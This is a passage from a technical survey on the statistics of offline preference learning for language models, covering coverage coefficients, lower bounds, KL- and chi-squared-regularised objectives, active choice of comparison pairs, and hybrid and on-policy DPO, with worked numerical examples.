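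The minimax proofs also use averages. They bound the worst-case loss from below by the average loss over the plus and minus problems, which amounts to a prior that puts all its weight on gaps of order $\sqrt{C/N}$. This prior changes with the size of the dataset to match the hard gap, which a prior fixed before seeing the data cannot do.

At zero coverage, the average loss does not shrink with more data unless the prior links the unseen response to the covered ones. Suppose a covered response is known to earn 0.5 and the reward of a single unseen response has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Choosing either response loses 0.125 on average, however many covered comparisons there are. A sceptical prior can make the loss small. If the unseen response earns 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, choosing the covered response loses only 0.005 on average. But with 1,000 unseen responses that each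 have this prior independently, at least one almost certainly earns 1. Each has an expected reward of only 0.01, so the learner still chooses the covered response and loses almost 0.5 on average. For a language model with a huge number of possible answers, the result depends heavily on how the prior relates the rewards of different answers.

Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, use a prior to question pessimism. They study linear bandits with noisy scores and measure a policy by the loss threshold that it exceeds with only a small posterior probability $p$. Assuming a normal posterior, they bound this threshold by the largest value, over the $k$ responses, of a response's average advantage over the policy plus $\sqrt{2\log(k/p)}$ standard deviations of that advantage. They argue that penalizing uncertainty can increase the loss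 because an uncertain response may also be very good.

In an invented example, a covered response earns 0.5 for certain, and the reward of a rare response has a normal posterior with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.3. A rule that compares lower confidence bounds picks the covered response.

| Policy | Loss exceeded with probability 10% | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always the covered response | 0.48 | 0.18 |
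| Always the rare response | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| The rare response 73% of the time | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Pessimism does worst by both measures. The mixed policy does best by the measure of Petrik and colleagues because it never loses the full difference in either direction. They report the same advantage of randomising in simulations on synthetic problems. In those simulations, their algorithm, which minimises their bounds directly, also outperforms an existing rule based on lower confidence bounds.

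These gains depend on the prior being right. For a response with many comparisons, the data soon outweigh a poor prior. For an unseen response whose reward the prior treats as independent of the others, the posterior equals the prior. If one developer expects such a response to earn 0.6 and another expects 0.4, they will disagree about whether to prefer it to the covered response that earns 0.5, even if they have the same comparisons. More comparisons of covered responses will not resolve the disagreement.

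## Does penalising distance from a reference policy remove the dependence on coverage?

Developers who fine-tune a language model usually subtract from its reward a penalty that grows as the model departs from a reference policy. This changes the comparator, the policy against which the learner is measured, from the one that earns the most reward to one that trades reward against closeness to the reference policy. Several recent papers prove that learners can approach this new comparator much faster than the earlier lower bounds allow, so the penalty can appear to avoid the coverage problem.

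For one prompt, the KL-regularised objective is

$$J_\eta(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}.$$

A larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. The optimum is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi_\eta(a)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta r(a)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)\,e^{\eta r(b)}.$$

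To see this, solve the formula for $r(a)$ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

$$J_\eta(\pi)=\frac1\eta\log Z-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\eta).$$

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\eta$, so $\pi_\eta$ is the unique optimum. A learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of it by $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_\eta)/\eta$. We call this shortfall the regularised loss, and the shortfall in true reward the reward loss.

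### A cap on the coverage coefficient

If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then $Z$ is at least 1 and $e^{\eta r(a)}$ is at most $e^{\eta R}$. Hence

$$\frac{\pi_\eta(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\le e^{\eta R}.$$

When the reference policy also produced the data, as most of these papers assume, the regularised optimum has a coverage coefficient of at most $e^{\eta R}$, whatever the rewards are. The table shows this cap for three values of $\eta R$. Response 3 in the first section's example makes up 0.1% of the data, and the table also shows what happens to it if it earns $R$ and all other responses earn 0.

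| $\eta R$ | Cap on the ratio | Actual ratio for response 3 | Probability of response 3 under $\pi_\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 129 | 13% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 957 | 96% |

At $\eta R=2$ the regularised optimum is well covered because it rarely gives the best response. At $\eta R=10$ it almost always gives that response, and its coefficient is close to the best policy's coefficient of 1,000.

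The change of comparator is clearest when some responses are unseen. In the earlier example, the data contained only response 1, one of two unseen responses earned 1, and every learner lost at least 1/2 on one of the two problems. If the reference policy always gives response 1, any policy that sometimes gives another response has an infinite penalty, so the regularised optimum gives response 1 on both problems. A learner that copies the data then has zero regularised loss, but its reward loss is still 1 on both problems.

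### The reward that the new comparator gives up

Let $\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}}$ be any policy with coverage coefficient $C$ relative to the reference policy. The logarithm in its KL divergence is never above $\log C$, so its penalty is at most $\frac1\eta\log C$. The regularised optimum has at least as high a value of $J_\eta$ as this policy, and its true reward is at least its value of $J_\eta$. Therefore

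$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}})-J(\pi_\eta)\ \le\ \frac1\eta\log C.$$

The regularised optimum can come close to this limit. Suppose the reference policy gives the best response with probability $1/C$, and all other responses earn less by the same gap. The largest reward loss over all such gaps is $x/\eta$, where $x$ solves $x\,e^{x+1}=C-1$. For $C=1{,}000$ this is $4.4/\eta$, and the limit is $6.9/\eta$. With $\eta=10$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest loss is 0.44. It occurs at a gap of 0.54, where the regularised optimum gives the best response only 18% of the time.

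By this bound, a developer who wants a shortfall of at most 0.05 against every policy with $C=1{,}000$ needs $\eta$ to be about 138. The cap $e^{\eta}$ on the coverage coefficient is then about $10^{60}$, which is too large to be useful. Keeping $\eta$ small enough for the comparator to be well covered gives up reward, and raising it to recover that reward brings back the original coverage problem.

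### Why the regularised loss falls faster

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that about $1/\varepsilon$ data points are enough for a regularised loss of $\varepsilon$ when the data cover the regularised optimum. Earlier guarantees needed either about $1/\varepsilon^2$ data points or a much stronger coverage condition. For example, *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) also reaches $1/\varepsilon$, but its analysis requires the reference policy to cover every policy.

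Their learner estimates the rewards from scored responses by least squares, makes the estimates pessimistic, and reweights the reference policy by their exponential. Let $e(a)$ be the error of the estimate for response $a$. The regularised loss is at most

$$\eta\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\tilde\pi}\big[e(a)^2\big],$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is a policy somewhere between the learned one and the regularised optimum. The error enters as a square because the objective is curved and flat at its maximum. The usual argument for pessimism misses this. It bounds the loss by the average error under the comparator, the two penalty terms cancel along the way, and only an error of order $1/\sqrt N$ remains.

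Covering the optimum is enough, even though the policy $\tilde\pi$ depends on the errors, because the estimates are pessimistic. With high probability every estimate is too low, and the responses with the largest errors lose the most probability as the policy moves from the optimum towards the learned policy. The average squared error is therefore largest under the optimum, so the bound holds with $\pi_\eta$ in place of $\tilde\pi$.

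For one prompt with $A$ responses, the squared error of a response is about one over the number of times it appears, or $1/(N\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a))$. Averaging this under $\pi_\eta$ gives a sum of $A$ ratios, each at most $C$. The regularised loss is therefore of order

$$\frac{\eta AC}{N},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $C$ is now the coefficient of the regularised optimum. The coefficient is still there, although the loss shrinks faster with $N$.

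### The hard instance under the KL penalty

Zhao and colleagues also prove that no learner can remove this factor. For $C$ between 2 and $e^{\eta/4}$ and sufficiently small $\varepsilon$, some problem requires a number of data points of order at least

$$C\,\min\!\left(\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon},\ \frac1{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

times a factor for the size of the reward class. Earlier lower bounds contained $1/\varepsilon$ or the coverage coefficient, but not their product. Some upper limit on $C$ is unavoidable because the regularised optimum can never have a coefficient above $e^{\eta}$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

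The construction again uses a rare and a common response on each prompt, but it places their rewards differently.

| Response | Share of the data | Reward | Probability under $\pi_\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | $1/C$ | $1/2+\delta$ or $1/2-\delta$ | $\sigma(\eta\delta)$ or $\sigma(-\eta\delta)$ |
| Common | $1-1/C$ | $1/2-\frac1\eta\log(C-1)$ | the remainder |

The common response has a lower reward, by an amount that exactly offsets its higher frequency, so if $\delta$ were zero, the regularised optimum would give each response half of the time. The sign in front of $\delta$ determines which response the optimum favours, and the learner has to infer that sign from the few appearances of the rare response.

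For any policy, the regularised losses on the plus and minus problems sum to at least $\frac2\eta\log\cosh\frac{\eta\delta}{2}$, which is about $\eta\delta^2/4$ when $\eta\delta$ is small. The scores are the same as in the earlier two-response problem, so the divergence between datasets is still about $8\delta^2N/C$. With $\delta=\sqrt{C/(8N)}$ again, every learner has a regularised loss of at least about $0.003\,\eta C/N$ on one of the problems. When $\eta\delta$ is large, the sum of the losses grows in proportion to $\delta$ instead, which gives the same square-root rate as the unregularised problem.

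Once the data are large enough for $\delta$ to be smaller than $\frac1\eta\log(C-1)$, the rare response is the better one on both problems. A learner that maximised only reward and knew this class of problems would always give the rare response, with no loss of reward. The only difficulty is finding the right mixture of responses. With $\eta=10$, $C=10$ and 100,000 data points, the lower bound on the regularised loss is about 0.000003. The regularised optimum has a reward about 0.11 lower than the rare response, a gap tens of thousands of times larger than the bound.

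Kang also separates finding the top-ranked response from recovering the whole regularised policy. The exponential rate described earlier applies only to finding the top-ranked response, because a fitted reward can rank the correct response first and still induce a policy with the wrong probabilities. The guarantee for recovering the whole policy is of order $1/N$.

The faster rate applies only when the target $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/\eta$. The penalty can lower the comparator's reward by about the same amount, up to the factor $\log C$. A learner therefore reaches the faster rate only once its statistical error is smaller than this possible loss.

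Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, determine the worst-case rate over the whole range of penalties, up to logarithmic factors. For $S$ prompts with $A$ responses each, and with $\eta$ and $N$ large enough relative to $S$, $A$ and $C$, it is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\eta SAC}{N},\ \sqrt{\frac{SAC}{N}}\right).$$

For weak penalties this exceeds the unregularised rate for the same $S$ and $C$ by a factor of $\sqrt A$, because of ties between responses. Suppose 30 responses each make up 1/30 of the data, 10 of them are equally good and the other 20 are slightly worse. A weakly penalised optimum spreads its probability evenly over the 10 best, so its coefficient is only 3, whereas a comparator that always gave the same one of those 10 would have a coefficient of 30. $C$ can therefore be small even when each response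 is rare in the data, and the extra factor accounts for that rarity.

### Penalties with more curvature

KL divergence belongs to a family called $f$-divergences, which have the form

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\right).$$

KL has $f(x)=x\log x$, whose second derivative, $1/x$, shrinks as the ratio $x$ grows. The ratio is large for responses that the data cover badly. A function is $\alpha$-strongly convex if its second derivative never falls below a positive constant $\alpha$. The $\chi^2$-divergence, in the version with $f(x)=(x-1)^2/2$, has $\alpha=1$.

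For strongly convex $f$, Zhao and colleagues prove that a learner can reach a regularised loss of $\varepsilon$ with on the order of $\eta/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ data points, times a factor for the size of the reward class. This bound does not depend on the coverage coefficient. The learner needs no pessimism and simply fits the reward by least squares, then optimises the penalised objective. Zhao and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound.

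The reason lies in how far an error in the reward moves the policy. With a KL penalty, overestimating one response's reward by a small $e$ shifts its probability by up to about $\eta\,\pi_\eta(a)\,e$. With a strongly convex $f$ the shift is at most about $\frac\eta\alpha\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e$. The regularised loss is then at most

$$\frac\eta\alpha\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e(a)^2\big],$$

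which averages the squared error over the data distribution. A response with a share of $1/C$ has a squared error of about $C/N$, but it also has a weight of $1/C$, so the two factors cancel.

In exchange, the comparator moves much closer to the reference policy. The $\chi^2$-regularised optimum is

$$\pi(a)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,\max\{0,\ \eta\,(r(a)-\lambda)\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratios average 1 under the reference policy, and two positive ratios differ by at most $\eta R$, so no ratio exceeds $1+\eta R$. For $\eta R=10$ this cap is 11 instead of 22,026. In the earlier example, the $\chi^2$-regularised optimum gives response 3 only 1.1% of the time, and the KL-regularised optimum gives it 96% of the time.

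The guaranteed reward also changes. For a comparator that always gives a response with a share of $1/C$, the $\chi^2$ penalty is $(C-1)/(2\eta)$, whereas the KL penalty is $\frac1\eta\log C$. To stay within 0.05 of every comparator with $C=1{,}000$, this bound requires an $\eta$ of about 10,000, compared with 138 for KL.

Zhao and colleagues also simulated hard two-response problems. Averaged over 100 trials, both regularised losses fell roughly like $1/N$, and only the KL version depended on coverage. They found the same contrast in a linear problem with 100 responses. In a third experiment, on MNIST, the prompts were 60,000 images of handwritten digits and the responses were the ten digits. Under KL, the loss differed between two reference policies at small sample sizes, but the difference vanished as the data grew. This is a mild test of coverage, because one policy gave every digit 10%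 probability and the other gave every digit at least 5%, so no response was very rare.

Reversing the order of the two policies in the KL penalty weakens protection against unseen responses. The forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ becomes infinite when the learner drops a response that the reference policy gives, but stays finite when the learner adds a new one. Suppose $\eta=10$, the only covered response earns 0, and an unseen response earns 1 in problem A and 0 in problem B. The optimal policy under this penalty gives the unseen response 90% of the time in problem A and never in problem B. A calculation like those in the earlier two-problem arguments shows that every learner has a regularised loss of at least 0.09 on one of the problems, however much data it has.

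*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) excludes this case by assuming that the reference policy gives every response some probability. With pessimism, it reaches a $1/\varepsilon$ rate under single-policy coverage. The upper bound for separate responses grows with $C^2$, but the lower bound does not contain $C$, so the right dependence on coverage is still open for this penalty.

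### Greedy sampling

Wu and colleagues obtain the $1/\varepsilon$ rate for comparisons with the ordinary KL penalty and without pessimism. Their method, greedy sampling, fits a reward by maximum likelihood and reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the fitted reward. It is greedy in the sense that it uses the fitted reward as is, but it still samples responses rather than always giving the top-ranked one.

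Their coverage condition concerns the reference policy, not the optimum. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the distributions of the two responses in each pair, the coefficient is

$$C_{\mathrm{pair}}=\max_{a_1,a_2}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_1)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_2)}{\mu_1(a_1)\,\mu_2(a_2)},$$

where the maximum also runs over prompts. When both responses come from the reference policy, $C_{\mathrm{pair}}$ is about 1 (it uses the frequencies in the actual dataset, so it is exactly 1 only in the ideal case). For Bradley–Terry rewards between 0 and 1, the learner reaches a regularised loss of $\varepsilon$ with high probability if the number of comparisons is at least

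$$6\,\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\,C_{\mathrm{pair}}\,\frac{\log(M/p)}{\varepsilon}$$

for a class of $M$ candidate rewards and a failure probability of $p$.

This does not contradict the lower bound with its factor $C$, because the dependence on coverage of the optimum remains as a factor of $e^\eta$. Every policy the learner considers has a ratio of at most $e^\eta$ to the reference policy, so the average squared error under any of them is at most $e^\eta$ times the average under the data. This bound replaces pessimism in controlling $\tilde\pi$. The lower bound grows like $\eta C/\varepsilon$ and only covers coefficients up to $e^{\eta/4}$, so the greedy guarantee always lies above it.

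The difference is very large unless the penalty is strong. The factor $6\eta e^{2\eta+1}$ is about 120 for $\eta=1$, 1.8 million for $\eta=5$ and 79 billion for $\eta=10$. For $\eta=10$, the largest value of $\eta C$ that the lower bound allows is about 122. Greedy sampling may do better than its guarantee. In the simulations of Wu and colleagues, it did almost as well as optimistic methods, which favour uncertain responses. But those simulations let the learners collect new comparisons, used $\eta=1$, where the exponential factors are small, and included no pessimistic method.

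Their guarantee for general preferences has a factor of $e^{8\eta}$. The lower bound of Huang and colleagues does not apply because this guarantee is for a different, regularised game. In that game, neither player may give a response that the reference policy never gives, so the challenger cannot use response 4, which is unseen in the lower bound's construction. If the reference policy gives responses 1 and 2 half of the time each, copying it solves the regularised game exactly. But a challenger that always gave response 4 would still beat this policy 75% of the time in both problems.

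### Converting the regularised loss back into reward

The original lower bounds also hold for learners that optimise a penalised objective, so no penalty can reduce the worst-case reward loss below order $\sqrt{C/N}$. The regularised results are compatible with this because of the inequality

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}})-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \text{regularised loss of }\hat\pi+\frac1\eta\log C.$$

The last term does not depend on the data. With a fixed $\eta$, collecting more comparisons drives the regularised loss to zero but does not remove the reward loss caused by the penalty. A learner must increase $\eta$ with the size of the dataset to reach the best response, which raises the regularised loss again.

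The table balances the two terms for a bandit with four responses, a million scored data points, rewards between 0 and 1, and a best response with $C=10$. It omits constants and logarithmic factors from the statistical terms, so its numbers are only orders of magnitude.

| Method | Bound on the regularised loss | Possible cost of the penalty | Best $\eta$ | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL with pessimism | $\eta AC/N$ | $\frac1\eta\log C$ | 240 | 0.019 |
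| $\chi^2$ without pessimism | $\eta A/N$ | $(C-1)/(2\eta)$ | 1,061 | 0.008 |
| KL without pessimism | $\eta e^\eta A/N$ | $\frac1\eta\log C$ | 7 | 0.36 |

For comparison, $\sqrt{C/N}$ is 0.003. With the best $\eta$ for each, the bounds for KL with pessimism and for $\chi^2$ are $2\sqrt{AC\log C/N}$ and $\sqrt{2A(C-1)/N}$. Both still have the square-root form, with the same dependence on $C$ up to a logarithm. The $\chi^2$ learner achieves its bound without pessimism because its penalty for leaving the reference policy grows fast enough to discourage rare responses.

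KL without pessimism does much worse by this calculation because, under the bound, $\eta$ can grow only like the logarithm of the dataset size. A better bound holds if the data cover every response well. Huang and colleagues prove a related negative result for direct methods, showing that DPO still has no guarantee under single-policy coverage when combined with a supervised fine-tuning term, which adds a KL-type pull towards the data. They therefore replace KL with a $\chi^2$-type penalty.

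Regularisation therefore changes the loss being bounded. Whether the new loss is the right one depends on why the developer added the penalty. If the developer values closeness to the reference policy for its own sake, for example because the reference model writes fluently in ways that the reward does not measure, then the regularised loss is a sensible measure and the $1/\varepsilon$ rates are a real gain. If the penalty is only a safeguard against errors in the reward model, the developer still cares about reward, and a policy with a small regularised loss can almost never give the best answer, as in the first row of this section's opening table.

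## What extra information or interaction gets around the bounds?

A penalty for leaving the reference policy changes the loss. A developer who cares about the original loss, the shortfall in true reward, has to give the learner information that the hard instances lack. In the two-instance argument, the two problems have different best policies, and the learner's comparisons rarely or never include the response on which the problems differ. The divergence $D$ between the datasets is the number of comparisons that include this response times the information each one provides, and a small $D$ forces a loss. Apart from assumptions about the reward, a learner can escape the argument if it already knows the policy it has to match or can obtain comparisons that increase $D$.

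### A policy the learner already has

A learner that already knows the comparator policy can output it and have zero loss, however poorly the data cover it. In the two-response problem, the two losses had a positive sum because the comparator was the rare response in the plus problem and the common one in the minus problem. If the comparator is the rare response in both, a learner that always gives that response has zero loss in both. The lower bounds therefore limit how well a learner can match policies that it must identify from the data. The best policy usually has to be identified this way, but a developer's current model does not. The developer can keep using that model, so no lower bound implies that offline training must make a model worse.

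Zhan and colleagues' pessimistic learner maximises its worst-case advantage over a known reference distribution $\nu$, so it does at least as well as $\nu$ with high probability, and their coverage coefficient is zero when the comparator is $\nu$ itself. A developer who has only samples from $\nu$ can estimate its value from the average reward of $N$ samples, which adds an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

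Maximising the advantage over $\nu$ gives the same guarantee for scores as for preference data, because $\nu$ has zero advantage over itself whatever the data contain. Zhan and colleagues, however, describe the vanishing coefficient as special to preference data.

The choice of $\nu$ determines which loss the guarantee rules out. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, response 1 is known to earn 0.5, and an expert has written response 4, which nobody has compared with any other response.

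| Reference $\nu$ | Learner's choice | Loss if response 4 earns 1 | Loss if response 4 earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always response 1 | Response 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always response 4 | Response 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

The loss in the table is relative to the better of the two responses. With either reference, the learner matches that reference but can still fall 0.5 short of the better response. Knowing a policy therefore doesn't tell the learner whether it is good, and only comparisons of response 4 can provide that information.

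### More labels for the same responses

Human judgements are slow and expensive compared with generating responses, so a developer might keep a fixed pool of responses and pay for more comparisons of them. Drawing the new pairs at random from the same distribution increases $N$ but leaves the coverage coefficient unchanged. The developer can instead choose pairs so that a larger share of the comparisons involve the rare response.

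The table shows the effect for the four-response example, with shares of 89.9%, 10%, 0.1% and zero. Each entry is $2\Lambda/\sqrt N$, the approximate standard error of a response's estimated reward relative to response 1 when the rewards are close together.

| Comparisons | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random pairs | 0.047 | 0.45 | no information |
| 100,000 random pairs | 0.015 | 0.14 | no information |
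| 10,000 chosen pairs, half 1 against 2 and half 1 against 3 | 0.028 | 0.028 | no information |
| 10,000 chosen pairs after someone adds response 4 to the pool, a third for each | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

Choosing which pairs to compare helps with response 3 far more than collecting ten times as many random pairs. In the two-response problem, the learner can now compare the rare response with the common one every time, so $D$ is at most $N\delta^2/2$ and no longer depends on $C$. The floor falls from about $0.092\sqrt{C/N}$ to about $0.13/\sqrt N$, or from 0.009 to 0.0013 with 10,000 comparisons and $C=100$. Choosing pairs also fixes the problem in the earlier example, where people compared response 1 only with 2 and response 3 only with 4, because comparing 2 with 3 links the two halves of the data.

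None of this helps with a response outside the pool. There are no comparisons of response 4 to contribute to $D$, so the constant loss remains until somebody adds the response to the pool. The pool also has to be large enough to contain rare responses.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, study the choice of pairs for sequential decisions. Their learner starts with $N$ recorded data points without labels and may ask for $K$ comparisons. Apart from logarithmic factors, they bound the loss by a constant times

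$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{N(1-\gamma)^2}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,d_E}{K(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Here $C$ measures how well the recordings cover the optimal policy, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\kappa$ accounts for lopsided comparisons. The Eluder dimension $d_E$ is roughly the length of the longest list of questions in which no answer follows from the earlier answers. More labels shrink only the second term, so they cannot bring the loss bound below the first term, which depends on the recordings.

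A fixed pool of recordings may not be enough to learn the reward, even though the second term contains no coverage coefficient. Yang and colleagues analyse a strategy that draws the two trajectories for each comparison from two candidate policies, but the algorithm they test picks both from the recordings, which may lack the behaviour on which the candidates differ.

Their experiments show that the choice of pairs can matter a lot. The algorithm trains several reward models and value estimates, then requests a comparison of the two trajectories whose difference in value the estimates disagree on most. With ten comparisons per task, it reached an average normalised score of 65.3 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, while the best rival method reached 57.0. On a peg-insertion task it scored 79.0, while the same training method with random pairs scored 13.8. On a button-pressing task, random pairs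 did equally well. All the methods used the same recordings, so the differences come from the labels and how the methods use them.

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, find the same split when each label is a numerical reward. They bound the loss by a term for the fixed dataset plus a term proportional to

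$$\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}\big[\sigma(s,a)^2\big]},$$

where $\sigma(s,a)$ is the uncertainty of the reward model about action $a$ in state $s$. The ideal labels are therefore those that reduce uncertainty where the optimal policy goes. The learner does not know that policy, so their method estimates it from the labels collected so far. With a separate feature for each state and action, labelling reduces $\sigma$ only for the pairs it covers, and $\sigma$ stays at its starting value for any pair missing from the dataset.

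Their dataset term needs a correction because it uses the largest uncertainty among the states and actions in the dataset, which shrinks as the dataset grows even if the optimal policy takes an action missing from the data. The guarantee of Jin and colleagues avoids this problem by measuring uncertainty along the optimal policy's own path. Zhang and colleagues report that their method performs almost as well as a learner with every reward labelled. On a fixed dataset, no choice of labels can do better than full labelling, except by luck.

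### Adding new comparisons to old ones

An online learner can show people new responses during training. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, combine this new feedback with an existing dataset. In each of $T$ rounds, their algorithm draws one response from the current policy and another from a sampling policy, and a person compares them. It then refits the policy by DPO to all new comparisons and a random batch of old ones. An extra term in the objective lowers the probability of responses that the sampling policy produces, which pushes the learner towards unfamiliar ones.

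Offline data reduce the number of new comparisons an online learner needs. In the earlier example, where an answer could include a worked example and a summary, offline comparisons established the effect of each element alone but not the effect of combining them. The combined answer earned either 1 or 0, and the best other answer earned 0.5, so no amount of these comparisons could bring the loss below 0.25. An online learner only needs to compare the combined answer with the best other answer. The combined answer would win 62% of the new comparisons if it earns 1 and 38% if it earns 0, so 100 of them identify its reward with less than a 1% chance of error.

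For problems with $d$ linear features, Bose and colleagues state a loss of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,d_{\mathrm{hyb}}}{T}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the range of rewards. Here $d_{\mathrm{hyb}}$ counts the feature directions in which the old data vary very little, by at most order $1/T$. They also prove lower bounds of order $\sqrt{d^2/n}$ for purely offline learning from $n$ comparisons and $\sqrt{d^2/T}$ for purely online learning. They conclude that the hybrid learner beats both whenever $d_{\mathrm{hyb}}$ is much smaller than $d$.

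The upper bound cannot hold as generally as stated, because it conflicts with the paper's own online lower bound. An online learner could use $T$ comparisons to collect a dataset that covers every direction, treat it as the offline data, and then run the hybrid algorithm for $T$ more rounds. With $d=100$, $T=10^6$ and $d_{\mathrm{hyb}}=1$, the upper bound gives a loss of about 0.01 after two million comparisons, while the lower bound for an online learner with the same number of comparisons is about 0.07, ignoring constants.

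The conflict comes from a step in the proof that drops the contributions of well-covered directions. A direction along which the old data has average squared variation $\lambda$ contributes $\log(1+4T/(b\lambda))$, where $b$ is the number of old comparisons in the batch. Bose and colleagues choose $b$ of order $T$. The features have length at most 1, so $\lambda$ averages at most $4/d$ over all directions, and the dropped terms add up to at least order $d$.

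The simulated-dataset argument also gives a lower bound for hybrid learning. If the old pairs come from a rule that does not depend on the reward, an online learner could have collected them itself, so a hybrid learner with $n$ old and $T$ new comparisons loses at least order $\sqrt{d^2/(n+T)}$ on some problem. Old data can therefore improve the rate substantially only when $n$ is much larger than $T$. This is common in practice, because old comparisons are already paid for.

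Bose and colleagues tested the algorithm on a synthetic problem with 500 responses, 100 features and 500 offline comparisons drawn from the reference policy. Offline methods did poorly with this data. The hybrid algorithm reached a smaller loss than offline and online methods given the same total number of comparisons. The experiment is small, but it agrees with the reasoning in the example, where a few well-chosen questions supply the information missing from the offline data.

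### Sampling from a policy that improves

Kim and colleagues show that a learner can gain from interaction without a special exploration method. In their on-policy DPO, the learner draws a batch of $n$ pairs from the current policy, obtains labels for them, fits a new policy by DPO, and repeats. The target is the KL-regularised optimum. The first batch comes from the base policy and covers the target poorly, but training on it moves the policy somewhat closer. Policies near the target cover it better, so the next batch gives more information about it.

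The error follows a recursion. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the learner's parameters and the target's after $k$ rounds, and let $C_*(r)$ be the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance $r$. Up to factors for the dimension, the features and the range of rewards, their guarantee has the form

$$r_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{C_*(r_k)}{n}.$$

The general upper limit for $C_*(r)$ is $e^{2r}$. The table sets $C_*(r)$ to this limit and all other factors to 1. It starts at a distance of $r = 3$, where $C_*$ is about 403.

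| Total comparisons | Error bound, batches of 4,000 from the updated policy | Error bound, all pairs from the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 8,000 | 0.022 | 0.22 |
| 12,000 | 0.016 | 0.18 |

Almost all of the gain comes in the second round. With batches of 40, the first step would give a distance of 3.2, which is larger than the initial one, so the recursion would never start. Kim and colleagues therefore require a batch size above a threshold proportional to $C_*$ at the starting distance. They also assume that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the target policy varies enough in every feature direction, and that $C_*$ grows regularly with distance.

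Their offline lower bound, described earlier for comparison data, requires order $C_*/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to bring the parameter error down to $\varepsilon$. On-policy DPO needs order

$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C_*\log\frac R\varepsilon\right),$$

where $R$ is the starting distance. For $C_*=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, these expressions give 400,000 and 10,000. The coverage constant still appears, but it no longer multiplies $1/\varepsilon^2$. Kim and colleagues infer that the learner benefits most from large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when it needs precision.

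In the two-instance argument, the updated policy raises the share of informative comparisons, those with one response of each kind. Suppose the base policy gives the rare response 1 time in 1,000 and the regularised optimum gives it about half the time. About 0.2% of pairs from the base policy are then informative, compared with about 50% from a policy near the optimum, so each new comparison adds about 250 times as much to $D$ on average.

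Kim and colleagues also compared the two sampling methods on language models. For general chat, they started from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and used a reward model, ArmoRM, to supply the preferences. They measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Off-policy DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
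| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

On-policy training's 4-point advantage after three rounds fits the theory, but better coverage may not be the cause. It also gets new labels in every round, while off-policy training reuses the same data, so the two methods differ in the number of labels. On a summarisation task, the off-policy learner made five passes over the first round's data, and its performance stopped improving early and then declined. However, repeated passes over a fixed dataset can cause overfitting whatever its coverage. Other benchmarks changed little, and off-policy DPO scored higher on TruthfulQA, 57.2 against 55.5.

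Many rounds are practical because the labels came from a model. But on-policy DPO converges to the preferences of the labeler, whether human or model. If the reward model misjudges rare responses, covering them better will only make the policy reproduce those misjudgments more accurately.

### Drawing a rare response and writing it down

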